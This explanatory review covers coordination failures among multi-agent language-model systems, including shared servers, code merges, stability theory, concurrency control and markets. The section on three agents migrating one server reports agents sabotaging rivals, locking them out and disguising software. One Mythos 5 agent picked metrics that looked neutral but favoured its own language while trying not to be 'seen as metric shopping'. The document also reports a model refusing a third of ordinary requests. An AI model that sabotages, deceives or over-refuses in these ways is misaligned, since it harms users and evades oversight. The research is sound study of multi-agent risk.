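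*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem competitive resource overreach, in which each agent's request is reasonable but together the requests exceed what a shared server can supply. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it thinks success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. As with Jacobson's default, nothing would stop an agent from breaking such an agreement.

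### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic connects floods like this with how alike the agents are. When 30 agents built on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

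Such similarity matters more when the choice is between servers. Suppose 30 agents each place one job on one of two servers, and each server has room for 18 jobs. If every agent chooses by tossing its own coin, both servers have enough room about 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose 18 of the agents always make the same choice as each other, while the other 12 still toss their own coins. The server that the 18 choose gets 24 jobs on average, and it avoids overload only if all 12 of the others pick the other server, a chance of 1 in 4,096. Each agent is still equally likely to choose either server, so the extra risk of overload comes entirely from the correlation between their choices.

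Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured this effect with language models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to place it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so eight could succeed. The official status report still listed A as down, but each agent also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, which completed six while B stood idle. If the other eight agents chose A, the ninth had a two-in-three chance of success there but was certain to succeed on B.

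The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups, all nine agents got the same number. In others, each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed:

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
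| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when they shared a number and in 158 when their numbers differed. The overall mix of choices was almost the same, but each group completed about two more jobs when its members didn't all respond alike. The remedy is unreliable, because Haiku's agents chose A whatever the number and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

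Because the agents behaved alike, they also swung between servers, much like the swing on the ARPANET. With both servers working normally, all 16 GPT-6 Luna agents chose server A. The ten that A turned away all moved to B, which had room for two, and the remaining eight went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups when the agents could see how many requests each server had just received. When they couldn't, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

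Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Experiments with copies of one model probably overstate how similar agents from separate companies would be. But during an outage, when capacity is often scarcest, agents that read the same status page share much of their input.

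### Three languages for one server

Better timing or a waiting list could have helped the agents on the job queue, but neither would have been enough in another of Anthropic's experiments, where the agents' instructions contradicted each other.

Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran the back end of an application, written in Python. Each agent had instructions to move this program to another language, but their target languages differed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours. The company says behaviour in real use inspired the scenario, but it doesn't describe that case.

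All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other by stopping rival programs, blocking rival agents' access and disguising their own software. An episode could end in four ways:

- By force, when one agent locked the others out.
- By passivity, when all but one refused to take part any longer.
- By truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
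- Without a settlement.

Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In some Mythos runs, however, the conflict first ended by force and the agents later reversed that outcome.

The agents sharing the job queue had compatible goals, because taking turns would eventually have served everyone. The server conflict has no solution that satisfies every agent, because only one version of the program can be in use. Whichever language is in place, two agents still have a reason to replace it. Like BAD GADGET, the arrangement has no equilibrium as long as every agent follows its instructions, and acting more slowly or at staggered times would only slow the swings. The conflict can end only if some agents lose the power to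 act through force, or stop pursuing their goals by becoming passive or agreeing to a truce.

A truce therefore protects the server but not necessarily the users. In many of the successful episodes, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which was probably the best available outcome. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent that wanted Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, takes its title from this problem.

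The 98 per cent figure comes from one model in one constructed conflict. The researchers chose the incompatible instructions, and the agents had administrator rights, so the figure doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. In Janz and colleagues' terms this was a hard contradiction, which software can find by comparing goals in advance. But the agents had three separate users, so somebody would first have to collect the instructions. Narrower permissions might be simpler. If the server let only one agent replace the program, the other two would be refused and could tell their users.

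### Agents that share code

Conflicts over shared code are often easier to resolve because a version that satisfies everyone may exist. That version is hard to find while many agents are making changes at once.

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. To change the shared version, an agent opened a pull request, a set of proposed changes that takes effect once somebody merges it. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad whichever model built them.

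Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing a fair amount of work on shared files. Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflict, but it doesn't help when every agent needs to change the same part of the code.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was one huge task. Every agent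 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini's solution was to have GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and leave the rest to the new compiler. If Linux then failed to work, the bug had to involve the remaining files. The agents could now find different bugs in different files. Like the different numbers in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the random selection gave identical agents different inputs. The new compiler eventually reached 100,000 lines and could build Linux, at a cost of just under $20,000.

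The task claims in Carlini's experiment worked partly because the version-control software enforced them. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports that claims agents can ignore don't prevent duplicated work on their own, but do when the agents also share a record of the work.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how much it helps to assign tasks in advance. Teams of one to five copies of a model had 20 small programming tasks, some of which depended on others. Even a perfectly organised team faces a limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *s* agents can finish at most

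1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. For five agents, that is about 3.6 times if *p* is 0.9, but only 1.2 times if *p* is 0.2. In one version of the experiment, a program assigned the tasks beforehand. In the other, the agents chose their own:

| Median result | Assigned tasks | Self-chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
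| Delay caused by the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work or attempted tasks before the earlier ones were ready. In one run, all three agents claimed the same first task, and two planned to round numbers to different lengths. These teams also sent many more messages, some only to report that an agent was idle. Their one advantage was that faster agents could pick up tasks a slow one hadn't finished.

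The comparison probably overstates how well the teams that chose their own tasks did. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that ran out of time, and only these teams needed retries, 91 in total. On the other hand, the program that assigned the tasks had information about every dependency from the start, which is seldom possible in a real project.

In all these projects, the agents worked for one owner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of agents with separate users, which is closer to infrastructure that several companies manage. In what they call contradictory tasks, both users wanted changes to the same piece of code. The obvious solutions clashed, but the researchers had checked that a joint one existed. In complementary tasks, the two changes had to fit together, for example by using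 the same data format. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both users:

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
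| Exchanging messages, with both requests visible | 56% | 83% |

When agents worked at the same time on contradictory tasks, 58 per cent of the failures were cases in which each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Simply knowing about the other agent made no significant difference. Messages alone helped little, partly because agents read them late or agreed on a design and still produced code that clashed. Seeing the other agent's full request helped much more. Taking turns also recovered most of the loss, as the theory of congestion games would suggest, but with a hundred agents each would have to wait for 99 others.

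*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies changes that merge without conflicts and then fail because the agents worked from out-of-date information.

### Whether better models will coordinate better

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that more capable models might solve these problems without special safeguards. Newer models merged more of their work and settled the server conflict more often. In a further test, groups of four agents had to pool their facts to make the right decision, because each agent knew some that the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

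Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and their greater skill let them use force sooner. The company calls cooperation and other capabilities orthogonal, meaning that they vary independently, but its results don't support so strong a claim, since the oldest models did badly in both the server and the game experiments. Coordination seems to have improved across generations, but unevenly. All the models came from one company, so the experiments can't separate the effects of greater capability from those of other changes in training.

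The gap between one agent and two has also persisted in a newer model. *CooperBench* (2026) found that pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both tasks. Relative to a single agent, pairs built on Opus 4.8 did worse than this on Mediratta and colleagues' contradictory tasks and better on the complementary ones. The benchmarks differ too much to show a trend, but neither suggests that programming skill alone closes the gap.

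Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that sophistication can do harm. Seven agents built on very small language models repeatedly competed for a resource that only some could use. Groups that combined different models with learning from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never when there was plenty of room.

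However, the agents in the simplest group made the same independent random choices that Mori and Johnson used for comparison. This gave them an advantage, because their odds were based on the capacity and group size, which agents would seldom know in practice. Among the groups that learned, the one with identical models did worst under scarcity, which suggests that variety helped. Johnson's results are therefore better evidence for the benefits of independent choices and known capacity than for the benefits of simple agents.

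Some coordination problems may persist however well the agents reason. In Ezaki and colleagues' server test, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 crowded onto server A even though both models used extended reasoning. As in the dining philosophers problem, better reasoning doesn't by itself make identical agents with the same information choose differently from one another. Nine agents choosing at random with the right odds would complete up to 7.4 jobs on average, but completing eight every time requires some way to divide the work.

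Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could see all the waiting jobs and assign each to a server. They propose comparing this AI with a simple scheduling program that has the same information. If the program did as well, the benefit would come from seeing all the jobs in one place, and a more intelligent coordinator would add little.

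## Which guarantees carry over to learned agents

A program that assigns every job to a server works the same way whatever agents submitted the jobs. Most safeguards that engineers have proved for written controllers are less independent than that, because each proof assumes something about how every participant behaves. This table compares six of them:

| Safeguard | What it assumes about every participant | Can anyone verify this for a learned agent? | Can the shared system enforce it? |
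|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on reaction strength (ARPANET) | It never reacts more strongly than its limit | For small neural networks, within a fixed range of conditions | Yes, if the action is a number that the system can cap |
| Common back-off rule (TCP) | It cuts its rate by the same proportion after the same signal | Only by testing | No, but quotas or separate queues protect the others |
| Preferences without a dispute wheel (BGP) | It has a fixed ranking, and the rankings don't conflict in a ring | Rarely, since a ranking may be private or may not exist | Only by withholding options |
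| Potential function with small steps (congestion games) | It moves only when that lowers its own cost, and only a little at a time | Only by testing | In part: it can refuse a move but can't cause one |
| Fixed order for taking resources (operating systems) | It requests resources in order and eventually releases them | No need, if the system enforces it | Yes |
| Check at the moment of the write (Amazon's address updaters) | It makes every change through the program that checks | No need, if the system enforces it | Yes, if the system knows what the agent's decision relied on |

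A system can make any agent take resources in a fixed order, as with the forks in the dining philosophers problem. A limit on how strongly an agent reacts is harder to guarantee, but a theorem from control engineering makes such a limit well suited to learned agents.

### The small-gain theorem

George Zames proved the small-gain theorem in 1966. It applies to components that form a closed loop and are each stable on their own. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the gains around the loop multiply to less than one, any temporary disturbance dies out.

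Suppose a load balancer and a cooling system affect each other through temperature. A change of one percentage point in a server's load changes the temperature by at most 0.8 degrees, and a change of one degree makes the load balancer change the load by at most 0.5 points. The product of these limits is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a sudden 10-point change in load comes back as at most 4 points, then 1.6, then 0.64. Added together, these changes, including the original 10 points, never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If the load balancer could change the load by 1.5 points per degree, the product would be 1.2, and the changes could grow to 12 points, then 14.4, and so on.

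This calculation doesn't depend on how the load balancer makes its decisions. Its owner could replace a written rule with a neural network and retrain it every week, and the guarantee would hold as long as each version stayed within the limit. Delay doesn't affect the guarantee either, because it postpones a reaction without enlarging it. The condition for stable ARPANET routing, *ac* below 1, has the same form, but engineers needed both curves to calculate *ac*.

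A loop can be stable even when the product is above one, because reactions often oppose the original disturbance. A system designed to meet the theorem's condition may therefore react more weakly than stability requires.

It also doesn't cover the example of two servers and 100 jobs, because jobs stay where an agent puts them and the servers don't return to balance on their own. Delay matters a great deal in such a system. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows that a controller that repeatedly corrects a remaining error can correct up to twice that error at each step and remain stable if its readings are current. With readings five steps old, the limit falls to about 0.285 times the error. If the readings in the two-server example were five minutes older, two agents would each need a gain below about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

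*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the small-gain idea to large groups of learned controllers. Each agent gets a score that is zero at its target state and rises as the agent moves away. An agent's next score must not exceed a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' current scores, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. For every agent, the weights must add up to less than one.

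In a convoy of self-driving vehicles, for example, each vehicle's own score might have a weight of 0.5 and the score of the vehicle ahead a weight of 0.4. If no score is above 10 now and nothing else disturbs the convoy, no score will be above 9 at the next step or above 8.1 at the step after that, however many vehicles there are.

A neural network learns the scores while a verification program searches for situations that violate the condition. The researchers add examples near each violation to the training data and repeat the process until the program finds no more violations. They tested the method in simulations of vehicle convoys, drone formations and small power grids. The proof requires a bounded range of operating conditions, a list of which agents affect which, a limit on how sharply the controllers and the physical system can respond, and a limit on the error in the model of that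 system.

Those requirements are hard to meet even for one controller. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out that training uses a finite number of samples, while stability has to hold everywhere in the operating range. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) reports that neural policies are still hard to verify with existing tools.

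### Why a language model's gain is hard to bound

Calculating a gain requires measuring how much the input changed, but a language model reads text, and there is no obvious way to measure a change from "slow" to "unresponsive" in a status report. The model's actions are also often all or nothing. If an agent restarts a server once the average response time reaches 200 milliseconds, a change of one millisecond can trigger a restart. Hand-written rules can have such thresholds too, but an engineer can find them in the code.

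Randomness is also a problem, because no finite gain describes a model that can respond differently to the same report. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of connecting language-model agents. A simple chain was the most stable by a standard calculation of how fast disturbances grow, but it accumulated the largest error in 100 trials. Most of that error came from new random deviations that each agent added, while the calculation covered only disturbances passed from agent to agent.

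Tools also let an agent create control loops that nobody measured. Anthropic's agents started background programs to poll a job queue, so a limit based on how often the agents themselves made requests would not have covered most of the traffic.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. A conventional controller with a stability proof makes the adjustments, and the language model occasionally changes the controller's targets or settings. Engineers can then handle most of the model's faults with existing methods. Slow answers count as delay, a failed call leaves the previous setting in place, and a wrong answer counts as an outside disturbance. If the controller tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are limited in size, the system stays within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the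 size of the errors and the time between calls.

Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The template assumes that large errors have a known, low probability, which is hard to establish for a model that its supplier may update.

The shared system can limit the agents' actions so that it doesn't need to measure the model's gain. In the two-server example, a gatekeeper could accept moves one at a time, only from the fuller server to the emptier one, and never more than half the current difference. If both agents request to move 50 jobs, the gatekeeper accepts the first request, which evens out the servers, and rejects the second. This works for any number of agents, although the load stays uneven if no agent requests a move.

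A cap on how many jobs each agent may move is simpler, but it only makes the swing smaller.

### Checks when an agent thinks for minutes

The gatekeeper works because it uses the current load, whereas each agent may have decided from an old reading. Databases have long had the same problem, and their methods for managing simultaneous changes are known as concurrency control. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language-model teams are concurrency problems. A model may think for seconds or minutes before taking an action that lasts milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to change what it has read.

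Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a case on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find every program that was running a faulty version and repair it. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those programs, using whatever version the program was running. The agents acted in this order:

1. A listed the programs that needed repair.
2. B read the version number of its program, which was still the faulty one.
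3. B created the trial copy with that version.
4. A repaired the programs on its list, which did not include the new copy.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version. The system needed to check whether everything the agents had read was still true. Checking only the item being written, the check Amazon's address updaters needed, would not have helped because the two agents changed different items.

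Tracking what agents read is difficult because they read so much. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that reconstructs each agent's reads from its network requests, but its guarantees cover only the reads it can observe. Lyu and colleagues report that in one of its tests it could not observe 74 per cent of them. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) reports that current software for coordinating agents doesn't track reads or writes at all.

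Databases have two standard remedies. One is to lock everything a task reads or writes until the task is finished. The other is to let tasks run freely, check at the end whether anything they read has changed, and restart any task that fails the check. Lyu and colleagues tested both on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, along with their own system, CoAgent. The table compares speed and the cost of running the model with letting one agent finish before the other starts:

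| Method | Speed | Model cost | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check and restart | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | About 5% of trials ended incorrectly |

The locks caused deadlocks because both agents began by reading widely, and each then needed to change something the other had locked. Acquiring locks in a fixed order would prevent this, but an agent often learns which resources it needs only as it works. If it holds resource 7 and finds that it needs resource 3, it must release 7 and may have to redo several minutes of work. Restarting an agent also means redoing work, and Mraz and colleagues add that the restarted agent may not repeat its earlier steps.

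CoAgent ranks the agents before they start, and the final result should match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later one, which decides what to repair. If two changes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes them and applies them again, so it prepares a way to undo each change in advance. Irreversible actions, such as payments, must wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished. In the trial-copy case, agent B received a notice and changed one setting. The two tasks took 33 seconds, compared with 50 when one agent waited for the other.

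Agents that notify each other of changes but have no ranking can keep making changes forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. The first sets *x* to 4, and the second sets *y* to 2. If the first agent then responds to the change in *y*, it sets *x* to 1, the second sets *y* to 0.5, and they continue without end. If the first agent ranks above the second, it ignores the second's changes, and they stop with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2.

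The system can enforce most of CoAgent's rules by blocking any action that does not go through its approved tools. But the proof also assumes that agents correctly judge what to repair when they receive a notice. Agents using an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, failed to do this in five of 100 trials, each of which involved only two agents. A better model might fail less often, but nobody can prove in advance that it will always judge correctly.

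### Stable systems with unresolved goals

Quotas, locks and caps on change limit what agents can do. Other safeguards depend on the agents' goals, including whether they back off voluntarily or accept a worse outcome for themselves. A system that relies only on limits can avoid collapse without satisfying its users.

Anthropic's three agents were each told to move the same program to a different language. A quota would have stopped them from flooding the server, and a lock would have stopped them from overwriting each other's half-finished work. With both, they could have taken turns and each finished its task without an error. But the program would have ended up in the last agent's language, and the other two users would not have got what they asked for. CoAgent's guarantee explicitly excludes such cases, because it applies only when each agent can succeed regardless of the order they run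 in. Lyu and colleagues classify a failure to meet this condition as a fault in the tasks, not in concurrency control.

Limits could also slow or freeze BAD GADGET, the ring of three networks whose routes never settle, but at least one network would always prefer another available route to the one it was using.

Learned agents make such conflicts harder to find in advance. Asking an agent to choose between every pair of options, which takes 45 questions for ten options, doesn't show whether its preference between two options changes when a third becomes available. Jaggard and Ramachandran showed that one router with that inconsistency can make a network oscillate. A quick general test is unlikely to exist, because Jaggard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a group of agents always settles is PSPACE-complete, even if each agent has a short, known rule. Unless NP equals PSPACE, which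 most computer scientists doubt, some stable systems have no short proof of stability that can be checked quickly.

In a congestion game, a system that knows the cost of every resource at every load can calculate the potential and reject any move that would not lower it. The agents then can't cycle forever, whatever they have learned. They can still settle on a poor allocation, because the system can offer them a better move but can't make them choose it. The GPT agents, for example, stayed on a crowded road although the other was almost empty.

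### Enforcing limits at the interface

Researchers and engineers disagree about where coordination should take place. One approach is to put limits at the interface where agents' requests reach the shared system. Its main advantage is that nobody has to understand the agents. A quota is ordinary code that engineers can test, and it stays in force when a supplier replaces its model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason not to rely on approving each agent separately. It warns that a collection of safe agents may not be safe as a group, even when one organisation controls them all, and that agents built on similar models may fail together.

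Critics can object that a limit protects only the route it covers. A quota for each program would not have stopped Anthropic's agents from starting more programs, so the system would have to count requests by owner. Limits can also delay repairs. If an agent may move only five jobs a minute, it needs ten minutes to move 50 off a failing server. An operator could raise the cap in an emergency, but someone would have to recognise the emergency first. These objections are mostly about choosing good limits. The conflict between users' goals is a deeper problem because no quota resolves it.

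### A coordinator around the entangled parts

Another option is to give a coordinator the authority to compare agents' requests before any agent acts and choose whose goal comes first. A coordinator for everything would be slow, and separate companies might not accept its authority. Supporters of this approach therefore propose a coordinator only where agents' needs depend heavily on each other, with lighter methods such as prices elsewhere.

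Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, worked out when prices are enough. In their model, a service may need capacity on several machines. The guarantee applies if, for any two machines, either all the services that depend on one also depend on the other, or no service depends on both. Tree-shaped systems always satisfy this condition.

Suppose machines P and Q can each handle one job, and the system accepts the highest bids first:

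| | Separate needs | Crossing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1, worth 7 | needs P | needs P |
| Job 2, worth 10 | needs P | needs P and Q |
| Job 3, worth 6 | needs Q | needs Q |
| Highest bids first | jobs 2 and 3, worth 16 | job 2, worth 10 |
| Best possible choice | jobs 2 and 3, worth 16 | jobs 1 and 3, worth 13 |

In the right-hand column, the lists for P and Q overlap at job 2, but neither contains the other. Accepting the highest bid then blocks two jobs that are worth more together. Prices of 6 for P and 5 for Q would still produce the best result here, because jobs 1 and 3 can pay them, while job 2 needs both and would cost 11. With more complicated overlaps of this kind, such prices may not exist.

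When the condition holds, agents also have no reason to lie about what a job is worth, provided that the system finds the best allocation and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In simulations of a tree-shaped system with these payments, no agent gained by lying. With one crossing, and with the system still accepting the highest bids first, agents could gain by lying at 13 of the 20 levels of competition tested. A tree-shaped system still needs the right payment rule, because a simpler market that adjusted prices step by step could be manipulated there at 12 of the 20 levels.

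The crossing itself reduced value only slightly. At high load, the system missed the best allocation in 14.7 per cent of rounds, but even the worst round achieved 95 per cent of the best possible value. Lovén and colleagues then added a coordinator that managed the entangled machines and offered the other agents one simple service with a fixed capacity. The coordinator made the allocation of that capacity exact and reduced typical delay by 17 per cent, largely because the system accepted about 18 fewer tasks per round, out of 92. The total value of the work also fell slightly. In this simulation, the coordinator's main benefit was removing the incentive to lie, not increasing efficiency.

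In a draft that Lovén co-wrote, Janz and colleagues go further and argue that some entangled systems must have central control or break down. One crossing did not cause a breakdown in the simulation, though real systems may have many. Janz and colleagues also note that market prices can divide capacity but are poorly suited to disputes about which goal to pursue. They add that the guarantees cover a single round of bidding, so they may fail once agents remember earlier rounds and learn from them. Even the company that runs the market may then have an incentive to cheat. Monitoring alone does not remove that incentive, so they recommend binding commitments, separate administration or competing providers.

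### Training agents to coordinate

The remaining approach is to train agents to handle conflicts themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest training them on examples in which agents anticipate and resolve conflicts, and rewarding them for learning when to yield, try again or ask for help. Training can cover situations that nobody foresaw when choosing the limits, and it can change how agents handle incompatible goals. The truces among Anthropic's newer models suggest that the way agents handle conflict can improve considerably between generations.

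The results of training may not extend to unfamiliar partners, which is the best argument against relying on it. Companies can train their own agents together, but those agents may later share a server with another supplier's agents. Each time a supplier changes its model or instructions, conditions change for everyone else. Yang and colleagues also argue that conflicts become almost certain as groups grow, however capable the model, and that instructions in a prompt give only "limited and brittle guarantees". Janz and colleagues consider joint training useful when nobody can predict the form of a conflict, but too weak to be the main safeguard for a service with firm performance guarantees.

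The claim about large groups is too sweeping, since capable agents might divide the work so that they rarely use the same resources. But if agents misjudged one conflict in 20, as in Lyu and colleagues' trials, and each mistake were independent, a system with 100 conflicts a day would make about five mistakes a day. That may be acceptable for reversible changes, given the extra speed. For payments, CoAgent makes agents wait their turn instead of relying on their judgement.
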